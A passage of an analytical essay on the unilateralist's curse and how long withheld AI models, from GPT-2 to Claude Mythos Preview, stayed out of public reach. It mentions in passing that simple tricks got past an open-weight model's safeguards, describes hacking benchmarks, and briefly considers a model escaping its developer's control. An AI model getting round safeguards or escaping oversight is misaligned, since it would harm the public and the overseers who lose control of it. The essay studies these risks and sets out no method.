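|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for being the deciding voice | 43% | 18% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

The essay argues that the curse affects naive agents much more than rational ones. Bostrom and colleagues accept this but doubt that real people can do the calculation, and the table suggests a further reason not to rely on it. Private caution more than halves the risk of a harmful release, but it also blocks some good releases. A vote reduces the risk much further and blocks far fewer good ones.

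### How soon the first release comes

The unilateralist's curse concerns whether anyone will act, but for a withheld model, how soon someone will act matters more in practice. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose six groups could each publish an equivalent model. Each would take 24 months on average, at a constant rate, and none of them influences the others. Their rates add up, so the first model appears after 24 ÷ 6 = 4 months on average. The probability that nobody has published after *t* months is

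$$P(\text{none by } t)=e^{-6t/24}$$

For the nine months that OpenAI withheld its largest model, this is 0.11, compared with 0.69 if there were only one such group. A developer may therefore be right that each of its rivals is slow and still badly overestimate how long it has before one of them releases a model.

In 2019 the Brown copy appeared after 189 days, or just over six months. A delay of that length would be ordinary with these numbers, though a single case cannot show that they are right. A constant rate is also unrealistic for the first few weeks, before anyone has had time to train a model.

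The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the delay from persuading one group not to publish. If one of the six drops out, the average wait rises from 4 months to 4.8, or about 24 days longer. Leahy's reversal would have added roughly that much delay if his copy had been good and he had been a typical member of the six. Doubling the wait would require persuading three groups not to publish.

Alternatively, if we ignore timing and each of the six holds back for good with probability 0.9, the probability that all six do so is 0.53. To raise that to 0.9, each would have to hold back with a probability above 0.98.

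### Where the assumptions fit 2019 badly

The formula treats every group's judgement as independent, but these groups had all read the same paper, the same announcement and the same arguments on Twitter. Correlated errors make a harmful release less likely. If the five groups in the earlier example always reached the same judgement, the chance of a harmful release would be 0.2, the same as for one group. If they shared a judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be 0.44. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013, working version) acknowledges in a footnote that real agents are likely to have overlapping information, and that allowing for this makes the model far more complex.

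Correlation also makes agreement less informative. A commenter on Hornbein's *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* (2020) gave the example of a population in which 90% of people take their opinions on a topic from one guru. Anyone who disagrees looks like a lone dissenter, although the majority view reflects only one person's judgment. The commenter concluded that people should form their views independently and pool them before acting.

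In the model, a group stays silent because it has considered the act and judged it harmful. In 2019 much of the silence came from courtesy or fear of bad press. Of five silent groups, perhaps only OpenAI had judged release harmful, while the other four held back out of courtesy. If the students Gokaslan and Cohen knew why the others were waiting, they had less reason to doubt their own judgement than the formula implies.

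A release also changes the choice for every group that comes after. The theory leaves this out because it treats release as a single act that either happens or doesn't. Salesforce and the Grover team published in September, when a model of similar size was already public, so they had less to lose by publishing. A group that expects another to publish soon will also think that going first does little harm. In the illustration with six groups, if one publishes today, it would have taken another 4.8 months on average for one of the other five to publish, so the release makes the model public only that much sooner. As the number of capable groups grows, a release becomes more likely, but each one makes less difference.

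This makes the curse much less serious for something like GPT-2, which OpenAI expected to publish anyway. It doesn't help when the first release does irreversible damage. Another of Hornbein's readers illustrated this distinction with the machine gun. If its inventor had refrained, someone else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some future inventions might permanently determine what happens to humanity.

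The model also assumes that an act has the same value whoever does it. This is roughly true of GPT-2, since a spammer could use the weights equally well whoever had uploaded them, but it is false in a race where each side distrusts the other's precautions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a developer that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, and finds that the developer becomes more willing to move first as its fear of catastrophe grows. The paper presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the cause is different, because the party that moves too soon is the most frightened one and not, as in the original, the most optimistic.

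Finally, some people who could publish a model do not have the common good in mind. They may want attention, customers or revenge. Sharing evidence with them or appealing to them to be humble about their own judgement will not stop them. If one of six groups able to publish a model is like this, the other five can only delay its release by holding back.

### Whether OpenAI or the students acted unilaterally

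This section has so far treated release as the unilateral act, but many researchers in 2019 thought that withholding the model was. Open publication was the custom in AI, and Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient, described GPT-2 as the first case of an AI lab refusing to open-source its work in the name of safety. On that view, the students were restoring the normal practice that OpenAI had abandoned.

The philosophers recommend deferring to existing customs only where everyone's deference would lift the curse. A custom of publishing everything cannot do that, because it guarantees that harmful models are released too, so their advice does not support the students. The custom was also weak evidence that releasing this model was safe, because it had developed around much less capable models. If most people followed it out of habit, the number who did so adds little evidence of safety.

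The unilateralist's curse applies when one party can force an outcome on the rest. Once several groups had copies, any of them could make the model public, but keeping it private required all of them to withhold it. Gokaslan and Cohen could therefore force a release, while OpenAI could no longer keep the model private by withholding its own copy. OpenAI could also reverse its decision, as it did in November, but a release is permanent. The curse implies that such releases happen too often, though any given one may still be a good idea, so this doesn't prove that the students were wrong to publish.

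In February, by contrast, only OpenAI had the weights. With a single agent there is no unilateralist's curse in either direction, only the ordinary risk that the agent's judgement is wrong.

The curse can also make a group too cautious. Bostrom and colleagues include cases in which any member of a group can block an act, such as a veto in the United Nations Security Council. The same arithmetic applies, but the most pessimistic member decides. For example, suppose any of five departments can stop a company's release. If each independently has a 0.2 probability of wrongly objecting to a harmless release, the company blocks it 67% of the time. A large lab, with its lawyers and press officers, may therefore be too cautious internally while the industry around it is too quick to publish.

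### Objections to the curse

Hornbein complained that people on LessWrong invoked the unilateralist's curse mainly to stop others from doing things. In his view, society already punishes people who don't conform, with penalties ranging from prison to lost funding, and a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. He listed people who had done great good by acting alone, among them Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov. He thought that when an act is dangerous, critics should describe the specific harm.

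Bostrom and colleagues anticipated the appeal to history and conceded that the principle might have done net harm if everyone had always followed it. They suggested that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They also argued that the curse may have been useful in the past because it offset an excessive deference to authority, which has since weakened, at least in science. They were franker in the working version, where they noted the awkward implication that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and warned that correcting only the curse could make matters worse if some of the old deference survives.

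Hornbein's examples are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. Schindler and Tubman defied people who were not trying to serve the common good, so the model does not cover their cases. Petrov, a Soviet officer, is an example of one person holding back, because he treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. But Hornbein's demand for specific harms is fair, and OpenAI's lightly tested list of misuses did not fully meet it.

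One party can also be enough to do good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the flip side of the curse. If a single state learns how to keep advanced AI under control and shares the method, other states are likely to adopt it. A norm against acting alone should therefore distinguish between publishing a defence and publishing the threat it defends against. The two can be hard to separate with language models, which can help to detect machine-written text as well as produce it.

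Another complaint is about who gets to invoke the curse. *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (NunoSempere, 2024) accused the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, of using it to restrain ordinary members. A member with a risky idea had to "build consensus", he wrote, while Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, gave $30 million to OpenAI on its own judgement. Eric Neyman replied that the curse applies only when other people could have done the same thing and chose not to. Hardly anyone else in the movement could have made that grant, so the funder could not learn from many others having decided against it.

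Neyman is right about the logic, but it only partly answers the complaint. A party that alone can act avoids the statistical bias, but it is just as likely to be wrong as any other single judge, and nobody else can correct it. A principle of conformity can also favour whoever is already strong. The 2013 working paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could break it up by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses do not learn to defer to one another. Labs that agree to keep their models private are likewise protecting their sales, even if they may also be protecting the public.

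Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but asked how often it matters in practice, since institutions often catch the errors of individuals. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to find the dangers. Armstrong argued that the curse matters most where such safeguards are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He placed future AI in all three categories but explicitly excluded the AI of 2016. GPT-2 was new and almost unregulated, but nobody seriously expected it to cause a disaster, so the curse probably applied to it in a mild form.

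Once a model's weights are published, later restrictions can do very little to limit its spread. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, trained a model called GPT-4chan on 3.3 million threads from the Politically Incorrect board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. He let nine copies of the bot post there for 24 hours. They wrote about 15,000 messages, more than a tenth of the board's total that day. Kilcher then put the model on Hugging Face. The site's owners restricted downloads after they noticed it, but by then people had copied the model and reposted it elsewhere.

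*AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'*, a forum post, presents Kilcher's release of the model as a case study in the unilateralist's curse. The writer was surprised that nobody had done it before, which could mean that many people had been able to and decided against it, or that nobody had bothered. Kilcher did see a benefit, since the model beat GPT-3 on a test of truthful answers, and the post identifies no harm from the copies. The case is better evidence of how little a host can do after a release than of the curse.

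That failure may have done little harm in the case of GPT-4chan. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the same sequence with a model capable of catastrophic harm. If the weights were public and the model could run on an unmonitored group of chips, it might be effectively impossible to stop people from using it. If only a few people had the weights, the authorities might still be able to intervene, but it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy.

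## How long later withheld models stayed out of reach

Since 2019, developers have withheld models far more capable than GPT-2. Some had a public equivalent within months, but GPT-3 had none for about two years, and perhaps for nearly three.

Withholding has also become less clear-cut. In 2019 OpenAI either published a model's weights or kept them, but from 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets customers send text to a model running on the developer's computers. Customers get the output but not the weights, so the developer can refuse requests, look for misuse and close accounts. Shevlane has argued for this arrangement under the name "structured access". A rival may now have an equivalent of a withheld model in its lab, or sell access to one under its own rules, long before anyone can download one.

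### GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release its weights. In a 2022 study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Cottier traced how long others took to catch up. DeepMind, a lab owned by Google's parent company, had a better model called Gopher by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It published nothing about Gopher for another year and did not release the weights, so the public could not use the model.

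Cottier dates the first equivalent outside a private lab to May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, when Meta released OPT-175B. That date is generous, because OPT-175B barely met his 2% threshold and he later judged it much weaker than GPT-3. Meta also gave the full weights only to researchers it approved, a group Cottier put at hundreds to thousands of people. A stricter standard would move the date to March 2023, 33 months after GPT-3, when the weights of LLaMA, a newer Meta model, leaked online. Meta had reported that even a fairly small version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

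According to Cottier, GPT-3 spread more slowly than GPT-2 mainly because it took about a hundred times as much compute to train and OpenAI had released no smaller versions of it. He estimated that the final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million, and that trial runs brought the total to about $49 million. Two years later, Meta spent an estimated $1.7 million on the final run of its replication, about a seventh as much, and $6 million in all. Most of the saving came from a new generation of Nvidia chips, which did up to six times as much work for a similar rental price.

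People without that kind of money could not replicate GPT-3. EleutherAI, which Leahy helped found, tried but reached only 20 billion parameters. That model used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and performed significantly worse. Leahy had matched GPT-2's size as a student with borrowed chips.

The lack of smaller versions probably mattered less. Replicators had no smaller model to check their code against, but the paper described the architecture, and one of Cottier's readers thought GPT-3 had a simpler design and fewer settings that needed careful tuning than a typical image generator. The hard part was the engineering needed to split one model across a great many chips.

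Cost does not explain the whole delay either, because much of it came from rivals that could build such a model but chose to keep it private. Cottier found nine other models in GPT-3's class, most of them from the second year after its announcement, and very few of their developers released the weights publicly. DeepMind alone could have ended the wait after seven months by releasing its model.

Another reader pointed out to Cottier that GPT-3 may also have been unusually hard to copy. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022, and by late August anyone could download a similar model, Stable Diffusion. Cottier answered that Stable Diffusion was roughly 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3, because it needed about a sixth of the compute and used chips about six times as efficient. His answer supports the idea that cost matters, but it also shows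 how much the result depends on the model studied.

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, but other labs still learned that the model worked. Cottier's best guess was that this knowledge brought forward similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. If he is right, a lab that withholds a model to slow its rivals loses some of the delay by announcing it.

### AlphaFold 3

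DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs built AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. The journal Nature published the paper on 8 May 2024 with a detailed description of the method but no code or weights. Outsiders could use the model only through a website with a daily limit. DeepMind withheld the code and weights largely for commercial reasons, since Isomorphic uses the model to develop drugs. After many scientists complained that they could not check the results, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

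On 9 September, 124 days after the AlphaFold 3 paper, the American start-up Chai Discovery published Chai-1, whose weights anyone could download for non-commercial use. The company reported a 77% success rate on PoseBusters, a test of whether a model can place a drug-like molecule within two ångströms (two ten-millionths of a millimetre) of its real position on a protein. AlphaFold 3 scored 76%, effectively a tie, since the gap was about four of the test's 428 cases. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on 11 November and made the weights available to academics on request. Six days later, researchers at MIT published Boltz-1, which had similar accuracy and a licence that allowed commercial use.

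Training data was less of an obstacle to rebuilding AlphaFold 3 than GPT-2, because most of the protein structures AlphaFold 3 learned from are in a public database, whereas OpenAI never published WebText. Replicators also had less reason to wait than Hugging Face had in 2019, because the release DeepMind had promised would be of little use to companies.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in). Anthropic's previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft,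 and more than 40 other organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model.

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale the same month. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested it and Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, pooled the public test results and put both models only about a month ahead of the existing trend in hacking ability. On that evidence, customers could buy similar hacking ability from a competitor within weeks of Anthropic withholding Mythos Preview.

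Then AISI got a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, even if the two models were equally good, Mythos Preview would do at least that much better on the first simulation in about one comparison in eight.

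Better evidence comes from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combined about fifteen hacking tests and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5. It attributed the earlier tie partly to the use of a weaker, early internal version of Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners had the stronger version from the start. Several of the early tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. GPT-5.5 therefore came close to Mythos Preview within weeks but did not quite match it.

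### What the June release changed

Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but with more safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, an improved version of Mythos, only to vetted partners. When a user asks Fable 5 about hacking or certain areas of biology, a separate program flags the request, and in most cases an older and weaker model answers it. Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

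The public therefore got most of the model's capabilities, but not the part that had led Anthropic to withhold it. OpenAI could not have done this in 2019, because GPT-2's useful and harmful outputs were both fluent text, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the filters. Anthropic still reserves the later Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations.

### When anyone could download an equivalent

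Chinese companies produced the first open-weight models with comparable hacking ability, but in July their models were still well behind. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. The best American models reached step 28.5, and the strongest open-weight model of June, GLM-5.2, had reached step 11.

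Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3, the successor to its GLM-5.2, on 14 August but at first held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It released them on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The release came 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A month after the release, Anthropic researchers conceded that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

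Anthropic was writing about a competitor's product and had an interest in making it sound dangerous. GLM-5.3 may have fallen slightly short of a match. By Zhipu's own figures, it was better than Fable 5 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's combined scale, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, but warned that some of the scores came from only a few tests.

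Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It published the weights on 4 November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, based on tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot's precautions had evidently left a good deal of hacking ability in place. Since Mythos 5 is somewhat better than Mythos Preview, anyone could download an equivalent of the April model after 211 days at most.

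Few people can run these models at home, but a criminal group could rent suitable machines. KIberblick put the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, compared with about six for the largest GPT-2, and called the hardware requirement brutal.

### Whether Mythos was a repeat of 2019

Anthropic's critics felt vindicated on the day it released Fable 5. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, summed up the company's strategy as "Scare, hype, release". He pointed out that several of the people behind OpenAI's 2019 announcement, including Jack Clark, now worked at Anthropic, and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warnings about Mythos. The timing of the release does look convenient, since Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. But Marcus treated Fable 5 as the dangerous model with some guardrails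 tacked on, and those guardrails blocked the use Anthropic had warned about.

Anthropic also had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019, because Mythos Preview had found real software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. During the delay, Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May.

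It is harder to say how much of that surge was due to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use, and Epoch AI pointed out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain.

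Another objection is that publishing Mythos Preview would have done little damage. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would probably have been "more or less fine" if the model had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without obvious harm. Later that month, developers had to disclose a series of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

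Even without the events of October, Lambert's comparison has a weakness, because attackers got GLM-5.3 only after defenders had spent nearly five months repairing software with a model at least as good. In April, attackers would have faced unrepaired software. A quiet September could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked, and the same doubt applies to the quiet on the forums OpenAI monitored in 2019. Lambert's better point is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI staff used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

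### How far behind open-weight models are now

The usual lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long the next withheld model will stay scarce. Several groups measured it in 2026:

| Source | Ability | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | May | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October | 6 to 7 months |
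| Raschka | General | December | 93 days |

AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* seems to show it widening again, but the two measured it differently. AISI compared release dates, while Barry's October figure runs to the time of writing, seven weeks after GLM-5.3 became public. Measured to the day GLM-5.3's weights came out, the lag was about five months, well within AISI's later range.

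The same choice affects the December figure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the date each open-weight model reached its score on a combined index with the date a closed model on public sale first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 more days had passed. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December 2026, was 175 days behind. Ergo was the best American open-weight model, so without the Chinese companies the wait would have been about three months longer.

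Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind Mythos 5 in hacking, more than twice its general lag. Moonshot's restrictions may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that developers chasing a high position in general rankings neglect abilities those rankings barely measure.

All these figures look back from an open-weight model that already exists, so as forecasts they make the delay a little too short. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi scored 337. No open-weight model had scored higher than Kimi, and nobody could say how long that would take. The lags also start from the day a closed model goes on sale, so they leave out any time its developer had it privately.

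### What seems to set the interval

| Model | Equivalent at a rival | Equivalent anyone could download | Training cost | Method published | Smaller version published | Capable rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | About 3 months | 189 days | $43,000 | Mostly | Yes | More than five |
| GPT-3 | 7 months | 23 to 33 months | $12 million | Mostly | No | About nine in two years |
| AlphaFold 3 | 4 months or less | 124 days | Affordable for a start-up | In detail | No | Several |
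| Claude Mythos Preview | Weeks, for a near match | 143 to 211 days | Not disclosed | Hardly at all | No | At least three, counting near matches |

Cost alone does not explain how long withheld models stayed out of the public's reach. Among the first three cases, GPT-3 was by far the most expensive and took by far the longest to reach the public. But Mythos Preview must have cost far more than GPT-3, and the public had an equivalent in about the same time as for GPT-2. This happened even though Anthropic disclosed very little about how it built models of this class. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture and training data of Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

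Cost relative to what rivals already spend is probably a better guide. In 2020 few companies had ever paid millions of dollars for one training run, while by 2026 several were spending as much as Anthropic or close to it. Rivals' willingness to publish matters at least as much. About nine groups could build a model like GPT-3, but almost all of them kept theirs private, so the public was no better off than if only one or two groups could have built one. Zhipu and Moonshot routinely publish their weights, and a release by one of them was enough to end the wait for a model comparable to Mythos Preview.

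Anthropic's large technical lead lasted less time than one might expect. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, as Epoch AI estimated, and open-weight models usually run four to seven months behind the best closed ones, an open-weight model should have taken 11 to 14 months to match it. It took seven months at most. Either Epoch AI's estimate was too high, which is quite possible given its 90% range of 3 to 13 months, or the whole field sped up in the meantime.

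The table provides almost no evidence about the effect of releasing smaller versions, because only GPT-2 had them, and AlphaFold 3 had a public equivalent sooner without them. The effect of publishing methods is nearly as hard to judge. With four cases and four possible causes, an equation can fit every interval exactly whatever the true causes are. The intervals are also uncertain, by ten months in the case of GPT-3. Finally, the table can't include models that their developers never disclosed, and DeepMind waited a year to disclose Gopher.

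## Attempts at shared release norms since 2019

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it also offered other labs guidance for future releases. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that AI developers build frameworks for weighing a release's benefits against its harms, both of which OpenAI had found hard to judge in advance. They also wanted better ways for outsiders to study a model's risks before release, and channels where labs could discuss unpublished work.

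Leahy had hoped for a norm under which a lab could delay a release for further checks without ridicule, and others would respect the delay. Checks and delays have since become common, but it is much harder to find a developer that held a model back because a rival was withholding a similar one.

### What came of the recommendations

OpenAI had the most to say about outside risk analysis because it had tried it. Each agreement with a research partner took a lot of negotiation, and the company concluded that no standard contract would work. It suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms, as some holders of genetic data do. But each additional partner could leak the weights. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of a leak is 4% with four partners and 39% with fifty. OpenAI avoided this risk with some partners by letting them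 generate text through a secure interface instead of giving them the weights.

The Partnership on AI, the industry body whose research director had praised the staged release, took on most of the work on frameworks. It co-hosted a discussion of publication norms with OpenAI in March 2019, and the two began a joint project in June. By November some members were trying out the Partnership's ideas. Salesforce drew on them when it decided to publish CTRL, and Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used a steering committee from the Partnership to help design a contest for software that detects faked videos. Salesforce published the full model, which makes it a poor example of restraint, although a meaningful review has to allow for publication.

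The project's main product was a May 2021 white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, with six recommendations for researchers, their managers and the conferences that publish their work. It recommended that managers consider possible harms earlier in a project and commend staff who point them out, similar to Leahy's plea that nobody should suffer for raising a concern. It offered little to someone like Leahy, who had already built a copy of another lab's model. Its influence is hard to trace because a year earlier NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had started asking authors about the broader impact of their work.

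The Partnership returned to the subject in October 2023 with guidance on deploying large models. It advised developers of the most advanced ones to begin with staged or restricted access, an approach OpenAI had tried with GPT-2 about four years earlier.

Communication between labs took longer to develop. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to work together on safety. None of the four usually published the weights of its best models, so the forum mostly connected companies that were unlikely to release a model like one that another member had withheld. OpenAI had the same problem in 2019, when it heard mainly from groups that sympathised with it.

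### From a delay to a paid service

OpenAI opened its paid interface to GPT-3 in June 2020, at first to selected applicants. It said that the income would fund research, that few small companies could run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. It set no date for releasing the weights and has never released them.

Hugging Face had waited in 2019 partly because it expected GPT-2 to be public soon. With GPT-3, rivals had no public release to wait for, and holding back for safety's sake would also protect OpenAI's sales. OpenAI probably had both safety and commercial reasons for withholding the model, but outsiders could not tell how much each mattered.

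Hugging Face had deferred to OpenAI's short delay in releasing GPT-2, but it did not wait when OpenAI withheld GPT-3 indefinitely. It coordinated BigScience, a project of about a thousand researchers, which published BLOOM in July 2022 as a public alternative. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion but generally performed worse, and its licence prohibited a list of harmful uses. Hugging Face's change of approach supports the suspicion that the restraint of 2019 was mostly courtesy.

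In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found that it did not go far beyond open-weight models that other developers had already published, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in November 2019, when it compared the full GPT-2 with a smaller model that was already public.

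### EleutherAI and Leahy's later position

In July 2020, thirteen months after he decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. The group began as volunteers on a chat server who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. They published a large training dataset called the Pile, then models of 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021 and 6 billion that June. Google's research programme lent the chips to train both models, as it had for the copies of GPT-2.

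Leahy gave the reasons in a June 2021 essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* He thought that much of the danger came from people knowing such a model was possible, which they had already learned from OpenAI's own paper. Well-funded organisations could build one whatever EleutherAI did. But safety researchers outside the big labs could not study large models closely without the weights, and he considered that study urgent.

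At first sight this looks like Gokaslan and Cohen's argument, which Leahy declined to act on in 2019. OpenAI had given misuse as one reason for keeping GPT-3 behind an interface, so by Leahy's own argument from precedent, EleutherAI should have respected that decision.

The best defence of Leahy's two positions is that he had wanted labs to be able to ask for more time, and OpenAI was no longer asking for it. The company was selling a product and had no plan to release the weights. A norm that required everyone to respect any decision to withhold a model, with no time limit, would give the first lab to build one a permanent say over who could study it. The two positions are compatible only if the 2019 norm covers temporary delays and expires once a lab stops promising to end them. Leahy's 2019 essay was about precedent in general and did not make this distinction so clearly.

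EleutherAI never matched GPT-3, so it never faced the hardest version of the choice. Leahy did not come to favour publishing everything. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that adopted a policy of assigning each project a level of secrecy. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* lists Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the letter's other signers.

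His later caution is consistent with his 2019 premise that a truly dangerous model would eventually come, but less consistent with the years he spent making large models easier to build. Releasing a 6-billion-parameter model may have been harmless, but people also learned how to make bigger ones from the published code and data.

### What safety frameworks allow when a rival goes first

By the mid-2020s the leading developers had written safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. These are roughly the decision-making frameworks Solaiman and colleagues had asked for. Three of the frameworks also cover the case where a rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards.

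The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

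The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some measures to the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Whether DeepMind follows them may depend on whether other developers do.

A note in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 version went further and separated what the company would do alone from what it thought all developers should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

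The reasoning behind these provisions has some merit. If criminals can already download a model that writes working exploits, a company that refuses to sell a similar one protects few people. It also loses income and some of its influence over how the technology develops. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a broader version of this argument, writing that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

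How far the argument goes depends on the danger. With misuse, one model can substitute for another, so a second dangerous model may add little to the risk from the first. A model that might escape its developer's control is a separate hazard. Suppose each such model has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The first adds five percentage points to the total risk, and a fifth still adds about four:

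$$0.05 \times (1-0.05)^4 \approx 0.041$$

A developer could not reasonably call its own share negligible because four others had gone first.

Each developer could also cite the others to justify relaxing its own safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its rival limits this, but the weakest relevant competitor sets that standard. Anthropic's researchers easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards, so exceeding them is not a demanding standard. One careless release of weights could give every other developer grounds for relaxing its safeguards indefinitely.

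Anthropic's 2024 wording was also weak because it applied even when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. Two companies with such a clause could each relax its safeguards because it expected the other to do so. OpenAI's requirement to confirm what the rival has done is safer in this respect, though OpenAI itself judges the evidence.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI also says it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That would be closer to what Leahy wanted, but OpenAI does not explain in the passage what it would do if the others refused.

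### Proposals for joint limits in 2026

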